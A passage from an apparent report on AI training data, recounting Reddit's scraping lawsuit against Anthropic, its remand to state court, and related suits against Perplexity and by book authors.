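Reddit sued Anthropic in a California state court on June 4, 2025. This is the main court case involving preference data, because Reddit's evidence includes the 2021 study by Askell and colleagues, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, co-wrote (Fortune, 2025). Reddit's *Motion to Remand* (2025) quotes the study's account of how it turned Reddit votes into training pairs. (The motion dates the suit to January 2019, evidently by mistake, since that is two years before Anthropic existed.)

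Most of the complaint concerns the copying of Reddit text in general. Reddit argues that its user agreement forbids scraping and commercial use without written consent, and that Anthropic accepted this agreement each time its programs visited the site. An Anthropic spokesperson said in July 2024 that the company had been blocking its web crawler from Reddit since mid-May. Reddit alleges that its logs show Anthropic's bots visited more than 100,000 times in the following months. It says such visits raise its costs and can slow the site for human users.

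Reddit's other main argument is that Anthropic, by refusing a license, prevents it from keeping its privacy promises to users. Reddit requires licensees to use a system that notifies them when a user deletes something, so that they can delete it too. Copies of deleted posts do survive, as the history of Pushshift shows. But even with notifications, removing a post from a training set doesn't change a model that has already been trained on it. Reddit's concern for its users' control is also compatible with its commercial interest, since it sold access to their posts without asking them individually.

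The 2021 study is good evidence that Anthropic trained reward models on Reddit comments and votes, but weaker evidence of a breach of contract, which depends on who copied the comments from Reddit and what terms they had accepted. Reddit also cites statements by Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, that it was trained on Reddit data. These statements are weak evidence because a chatbot has no reliable knowledge of its own training set. Reddit itself quotes Claude as saying it could not tell whether its training data included deleted posts.

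Anthropic moved the case to federal court in July 2025, arguing that it was really about copyright. *Anthropic Tries to Keep Reddit Scraping Row in Federal Court* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) quotes the company as saying that Reddit's "mere labels" for its claims could not change what the suit was about. Treating the suit as a copyright case would help Anthropic, because fair use is a defense against copyright claims but not against a claim for breach of contract, and Reddit would struggle to bring a copyright suit over posts that its users own.

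Mediation in August 2025 failed, and Reddit asked the federal judge to return the case to the state court. Federal copyright law overrides a state-law claim if the material is of a kind that copyright covers and the claim protects rights equivalent to those of copyright. The judge, Trina Thompson, found that Reddit's content probably met the first condition. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026), she reasoned that the site is essentially a store of natural human discussion.

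Reddit's claims did not meet the second condition because each required proof of something besides copying. The contract claim concerns how and why Anthropic accessed the site. According to Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* (2026), the judge treated the claim that Anthropic interfered with Reddit's contracts as a matter of users' privacy. She sent all five claims back to the state court on March 30, 2026.

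Her order decides only which court hears the case. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*, points out that parts of it are easy to misread. For example, the judge writes that the user agreement binds Anthropic, but she is relying on Reddit's allegations. At the hearing, Anthropic's lawyer called the supposed contract "an allegation of a bargain", while agreeing that the user agreement allows bots on the site but not scraping. When Rijo wrote in late September 2026, Anthropic had not yet had to answer the allegations on the merits. As of early December, the case remains in the state court, with no reported decision on the allegations.

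### Disputes about training text and search results

Reddit's other large suit concerns scraped posts rather than preference data. Filed in October 2025, it accuses several data-scraping companies and Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, of taking Reddit posts from Google's search results. Techdirt's *Reddit's 'AI Scraping' Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) criticizes the suit as part of a wider effort by companies to charge for access to the open web. The criticism has some force, since Reddit is trying to control text that Google had already made available in its results. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reported in August 2026 that a federal judge had allowed the case to continue. Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal* (2026) adds that the judge rejected most of the defendants' motion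 to dismiss. That ruling, too, leaves the merits undecided.

In the largest settlement so far, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of pirating their books to train Claude. Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* (2026) reports that a federal judge has given the agreement final approval. The case concerned ordinary training text and how Anthropic had obtained it, and a settlement sets no precedent for forum posts or votes.

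If Reddit wins its contract claim against Anthropic, people who use the old datasets may not be affected much. A contract normally binds only those who agreed to it, and people can download SHP from Hugging Face or the TL;DR comparisons from OpenAI without visiting Reddit. A ruling for Reddit would matter more to anyone collecting a new dataset from the site, because fair use would not protect them from Reddit's terms.
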